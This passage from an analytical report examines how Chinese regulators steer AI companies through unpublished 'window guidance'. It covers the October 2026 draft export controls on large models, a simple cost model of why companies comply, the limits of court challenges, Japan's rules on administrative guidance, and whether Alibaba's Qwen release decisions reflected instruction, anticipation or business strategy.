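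Officials may also have had reasons to allow the release of the weights. Cheung and Wang argue that open models help China make up for its shortage of computing power, because developers elsewhere improve them and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. A senior engineer at Zhipu told them that publishing the weights changes little for national security, because most people lack the computing power to run such large models at a threatening scale, and the United States, which has it, already has stronger models. The engineer works for a company that publishes weights and so isn't neutral, but this view is consistent with what the government did next.

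### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October MOFCOM and the science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted technology exports. They invited comments until 15 November. MOFCOM's spokesperson said the ministries had listened to the views of "main companies" beforehand. The spokesperson did not name the companies or mention particular meetings, but the remark officially confirms that the government consulted the industry in private before publishing the draft.

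The draft is milder than the talks reported in July might have suggested. It would restrict exports of large models above certain thresholds. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV listed these as more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the top ten in the world. Stan (2026) reported the figures in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app or an API (a way for other software to send it requests), because the draft does not treat this as exporting the technology. Developers who open-source restricted AI technology would get an automatic licence, which the spokesperson said would be available almost as soon as they applied.

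Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max each have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). But the draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not apply to the weights Moonshot released in July. The outright bans are narrower, covering models trained on what the state classes as "core data" and agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

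Chen's proposal and the draft both sort technology by sensitivity, and Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) described the draft's version as a "tiered and categorized management approach". They differ most on open frontier models. Chen wanted a security assessment before release, while the ministries propose a nearly automatic licence, so the roundtable should not be read as an early announcement of the policy.

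One part of the notice took effect on publication, before the consultation ended. Anyone exporting a listed technology must now register first on MOFCOM's website, even if the export was already under way. According to MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), this applies to selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad, or letting its owner or controller become a foreign party, as happened with Manus. It also applies in "other situations" where the ministry expressly requires registration "by notice or other means". The text does not require such a notice to be public. MOFCOM could therefore rely on the published rule to require registration for a particular company or deal in a private letter to the company.

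On paper, the registration looks like simple reporting. Exporters give the names of the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value. The spokesperson said that exporters should judge for themselves whether they are covered. But the CCTV-affiliated account made it sound more like permission, writing in late October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to Stan. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters. If that report is right, developers may come to wait for an official answer before they release anything, as they already do with the CAC's model filing.

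## Why companies comply, and what unpublished guidance costs

A company deciding whether to follow window guidance has to weigh what might happen if it declines. A simple model compares the gain from ignoring the instruction with the expected loss:

*expected loss = chance that the regulator finds out × chance that it then retaliates × value of what it can withhold*

The company complies when the gain is smaller than the expected loss. What the regulator can withhold includes approvals, permits and government contracts.

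### The calculation with invented figures

Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator asks a chatbot developer to stop buying a foreign chip. Buying the chip would save the company 300 million yuan over the next year. The same regulator also has to approve the company's next model, and losing that approval would cost 2 billion yuan. The company estimates an 80 per cent chance that the regulator would discover the purchases and a 25 per cent chance that it would then retaliate by withholding approval. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.25 × 2 billion, or 400 million yuan, which is more than the saving. The company therefore stops buying the chip, even though it thinks it would probably avoid retaliation.

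Small changes reverse the result. If the company earns most of its money abroad and the approval is worth only 1 billion yuan, the expected loss falls to 200 million and the company keeps buying. It also keeps buying if monitoring is poor, because with a 30 per cent chance of discovery the expected loss is 150 million.

An instruction can also fail even when the company obeys it. If renting the same chips in an overseas data centre would preserve 250 million yuan of the saving, the company can stop buying them and lose only 50 million. It would then be complying while still using foreign chips. Japanese banks did something similar when they lent through housing-loan companies.

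The state can withhold a lot from AI companies because, as Zhang points out, it is a policymaker, investor, supplier and customer in the industry. It can also cut a company off from its users, as happened to ByteDance in April 2018, when its news app Toutiao temporarily disappeared from Chinese app stores over inappropriate content. But Zhang also argues that a government this invested in AI is not strongly committed to regulating it strictly. That should make threats against a leading developer less believable than threats against a small start-up with one product and one pending approval.

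Large companies do sometimes refuse. Alibaba and Tencent declined to give customers' loan data to a national credit-scoring scheme, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter. Both companies had much to gain from refusing, because the data were valuable to them and government departments had a poor record of protecting data.

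Nobody has measured these quantities for a real AI company. The model also leaves out companies that already wanted to do what the regulator asked and would comply however weak the threat was.

### Can a company sue?

Chinese courts do not hear suits against administrative guidance. The Supreme People's Court's 2018 interpretation of the Administrative Litigation Law lists ten kinds of official acts outside the courts' jurisdiction, and guidance is the third. The list also includes preparatory steps such as research and consultation.

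A company could argue that the guidance was really an order. Under Article 63 of the interpretation, it can sue without a written document if it can prove that the official act took place. Under Article 46, the court can order the agency to produce evidence that would help the company, and can presume the company's version of the facts if the agency refuses without good reason. Article 99 treats an act that adds duties with no legal basis as a "major and obvious" illegality, which is a ground for declaring it invalid. But it is hard to prove that a phone call was an order when the agency says it was only advice.

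In July 2026 the same court held that mandatory language alone does not make guidance binding when the guidance repeats existing legal duties, according to MLex's *China's top court clarifies legal status of antitrust administrative guidance* (2026). The ruling concerned a compliance document that followed a cement-cartel case. It leaves open how the court would treat a strongly worded request that goes beyond existing law, which a request to avoid a particular chip or investor might do.

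A second rule, State Council Notice No. 37 (2018), looks more promising for companies. Issued by the cabinet's General Office, it covers "normative documents" (规范性文件), official papers below the level of a regulation that bind people generally and that agencies apply repeatedly. Agencies must publish these documents and may not base administrative action on unpublished ones. The documents also may not unlawfully add to companies' duties.

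An instruction to one company usually falls outside that definition because it does not bind people generally. MOFCOM's 2018 rules on normative documents explicitly exclude meeting minutes and documents that deal with specific matters. A notice that officials send to dozens of companies in the same words and apply for months is harder to exclude. The 2025 notices about Nvidia's chips come closer to meeting the definition, although their contents reportedly varied.

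Window guidance to a single company therefore seems to escape both rules. Repeated, uniform instructions may violate the notice, but a company still cannot sue over the document itself. The legal scholar He Haibo (2021) explains in *论法院对规范性文件的附带审查* that courts can review a normative document only while judging a particular official act based on it. In *行政规范性文件直接审查模式的证立与建构*, Wang Qingbin (2025) finds that courts have remained deferential in these reviews for almost ten years and that agencies seldom correct documents found unlawful. Wang proposes letting people challenge a document directly, after asking for an administrative review.

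A company can challenge retaliation more easily than the instruction itself. If an agency unlawfully refuses to perform a legal duty, or fails to answer in time without good reason, Article 91 allows a court to order it to act. An agency that cited an unpublished normative document as its reason for refusing would violate Notice No. 37. But it could give another reason, such as a model's poor answers in testing, or delay, since the large-model filing has no clear deadline.

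The company would also have to return to the same regulator with its next model. The courts are not entirely separate from the agencies they judge. Supreme People's Court Monitor, a blog on Chinese courts, describes official praise in 2026 for collaboration between courts and government to improve the business environment.

### Japan's rules on guidance

Japan regulates the way officials give guidance. Under the 1993 Act, in Japanese Law Translation's *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993), as since amended:

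- Officials must rely on voluntary cooperation and may not treat anyone worse for declining (Article 32).
- If an applicant makes clear that it will not change or withdraw its application, officials may not obstruct its rights by continuing to press it (Article 33).
- Officials may not compel compliance by hinting at permit powers that they cannot or do not intend to use (Article 34).
- They must explain the purpose and content of the guidance and who is responsible for it, and put this in writing on request unless that would cause extraordinary inconvenience (Article 35).
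- When they plan to give the same guidance to several parties, they must draw up guidelines first and normally publish them (Article 36).

Under rules like these, a Chinese developer told to retune its model could ask for the request in writing, with the name of the responsible official. It could also decline and insist on a decision about the model it had submitted. A 2014 amendment added a right to ask officials to stop guidance, but only if the guidance has a basis in statute and seeks to correct a violation of the law.

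The Act has not ended the practice. The legal scholar Nakagawa Takehisa writes in *行政指導* (2023) that the Act's chapter on guidance neither restrains nor encourages the practice, and that officials give guidance as they did before. The Act also came too late to be tested on the Bank of Japan's lending quotas. The right to a written record helps only companies willing to ask for one, and a company that fears retaliation for disobeying may also fear annoying an official by asking.

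Some local governments in China have rules on how officials give guidance. Guangzhou's provisional rules for its market regulators define guidance as non-coercive and call for openness. They let officials give simple advice by phone or text message, but require a special procedure for guidance that may affect a whole industry. Henan province's 2017 rules include model forms for written guidance. Neither set of rules applies to the CAC's national office, the NDRC or MOFCOM.

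*美国行政法中政策声明制定程序及启示* (Song Hualin and Zhao Jingyao, 2024) compares Chinese guidance documents with American policy statements, which have no legal force but can bind in practice. More broadly, it recommends that Chinese agencies evaluate guidance documents before and after issuing them, which would help most where the guidance is written down.

### Is the method worth its costs?

Informal guidance is fast, because officials can call a company the day they see a problem. Zhang contrasts the pace of China's 2020–2022 campaign against technology companies with that of enforcement in America and Europe, where long legislative processes and judicial oversight often slow regulators down. The Chinese newspaper 金融时报, as summarised by Huanqiu (2026), made a related case for administrative antitrust enforcement, arguing that regulators can step in early and that changing course quickly often costs a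 company less than a long fight. Both comparisons mainly concern formal enforcement, but the argument applies at least as well to informal guidance.

Zhang replies that the same campaign was erratic, unnerving investors and deterring both investment and new entrants in consumer technology. Publishing the rules would not remove all of this uncertainty, since formal decisions can also be hard to predict. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) reports in *蛇年回顾*, its review of Chinese antitrust enforcement, that cross-border deals with a Chinese element became less predictable in 2025, as formal merger review grew more interventionist.

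Officials can lift an instruction quickly, as the pause on H200 orders suggests. This is useful when American export policy may change within weeks, but a company cannot easily plan a data centre around an instruction that officials could withdraw at any time.

Regulators can try out a requirement informally and write it into law once they know it works. Zhang cites Matt Sheehan's view that the United States could learn from China's targeted, step-by-step approach to AI rules. He Haibo gives older examples of policies that began in documents below the level of legislation, including limits on home purchases and the minimum living allowance for city residents. But He Haibo warns that, without effective supervision, such documents work almost like law, and that some enforcement officers know the documents but not the law.

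The people those documents affected could at least read them. When a regulator experiments through private calls, it learns from each company, but the companies learn little from one another. Private instructions also can't signal the government's intentions to the whole industry or help investors, developers and local officials coordinate, as Zhang argues published AI rules can.

Unpublished guidance is deniable, so an agency can use it to influence a sensitive matter without taking a public position that foreign governments might retaliate against. Vague public language leaves similar room. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, argues that the slogan "open source and openness", which Xi Jinping used in July 2026, is broad enough to let China withhold open models if it needs to. But deniability also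 makes official denials less persuasive, including true ones. The NDRC's statement on American capital, for example, left investors to work out what it had denied.

Private instructions also make unequal treatment hard to detect, because a company cannot see what its rival was told and cannot turn to a court to find out. A regulator may have good reason to treat two developers differently, for instance if only one sells to government agencies. Japan addresses the problem by requiring officials to publish common guidelines, which still lets them treat different cases differently.

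This calculation leads companies to over-comply. If the company in the invented example hears a rumour of the chip instruction and thinks it is 50 per cent likely to be true, the expected loss from buying is 200 million yuan. The company will then give up any purchase that would save it less than that, even if no instruction exists. It could ask the regulator, but asking might prompt an instruction.

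Unpublished guidance is easiest to justify when a problem is urgent and probably temporary. It is much harder to justify for standing requirements, such as the tests a model must pass, because the regulator has time to publish them and every new applicant needs to know them.

### How companies influence regulators

Companies that cannot appeal can still bargain. The best-documented examples concern published drafts, where outsiders can compare one version with the next.

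On 27 December 2025 the CAC released draft measures on AI services that interact like humans, such as companion chatbots. In a critique translated by ChinAI, Chen He, a data compliance manager at a large Chinese securities firm, accepted that the field was risky but thought the draft placed very heavy duties on companies. Chen expected AI companies to object collectively.

One likely objection concerned Article 15, which would bar providers from training models on users' interactions without their separate consent, unless other laws allowed it. Under the existing standard, a company could use such data by default if users could reach the opt-out switch within four clicks. Chen asked readers whether they would agree if ByteDance's chatbot Doubao asked for consent as soon as they opened it. Many would presumably refuse, and developers would lose data they use to improve their models.

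Ding expected the CAC to soften another clause, which required training data to reflect "core socialist values", because the clause would be hard to enforce. Regulators had softened a training data requirement before. The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures required developers to ensure that training data were true, accurate, objective and diverse, but the final version required them only to take effective measures to improve those qualities. The drafters of a related security standard also dropped a requirement to blacklist certain data sources.

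These changes are consistent with successful lobbying, but officials may have decided on their own that the first versions were unworkable. Bargaining over window guidance is even harder to trace because there is no published first draft, so outsiders see no sign of it when a company talks an official out of an instruction.

### Instruction, anticipation or business?

The same difficulty arises in explaining why a company changes course. Officials may have told it to, it may have guessed what they wanted, or it may have expected to earn more.

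Alibaba's Qwen models show how hard these are to separate. Qwen had been the world's most popular family of open models, with more than half of all downloads. In 2026, Alibaba kept the weights of the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 private and offered it only through its own API. Observers had predicted since early 2025 that Beijing would force Chinese AI to become more closed, and Alibaba was among the companies in MOFCOM's mid-2026 talks. These facts make state pressure an easy explanation.

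Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thinks business strategy is the more likely explanation. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that Alibaba, unlike the AI start-ups, is a huge cloud provider, so it can serve users on its own infrastructure and then sell them other services. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, had made a similar argument in the Taipei Times in April, citing the cost of training models and a price war that closed models might help a company escape.

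The timing and the behaviour of other companies support Webster's view. Alibaba had already released three proprietary models by April, well before the reported talks. The Strategist found that only Alibaba had stepped back from releasing its flagship models openly, while Moonshot and Z.ai continued to do so. A general instruction to close the best models would probably have affected them too. This doesn't rule out a private instruction to Alibaba alone, but no source has reported one.

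On 19 July 2026, two days after Xi's speech on openness, Alibaba said that Qwen 3.8 would be open. The Strategist calls the speech the likely reason, which would make this a case of anticipation. But Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 three days before the announcement, and Webster notes that Alibaba followed Moonshot in seeking a share of revenue from outside companies that run its model. Competition and a new source of income could also explain the decision.

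Teams within a company can disagree about its commercial interests. Moonshot technicians told The Strategist's contributor in May that their research team favoured open models, while the marketing team wanted the revenue from closed ones. Even a weak political signal might settle such a disagreement.

Better evidence could separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
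|---|---|
| Instruction | A notice, or matching accounts from people at several companies, that names the agency and the request and predates the decision |
| Anticipation | Internal messages about what officials might want, with no sign of a request, or a change of plan soon after a public signal and without a new commercial reason |
| Commercial interest | Pricing or revenue plans that predate any official contact, or similar decisions by companies with the same costs outside China |

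Even a leaked notice would prove only that officials had given an instruction, not that it changed what Alibaba did. The company may already have decided to sell Qwen 3.6 through its cloud. Ruling that out would require knowing what it had planned before the notice arrived.
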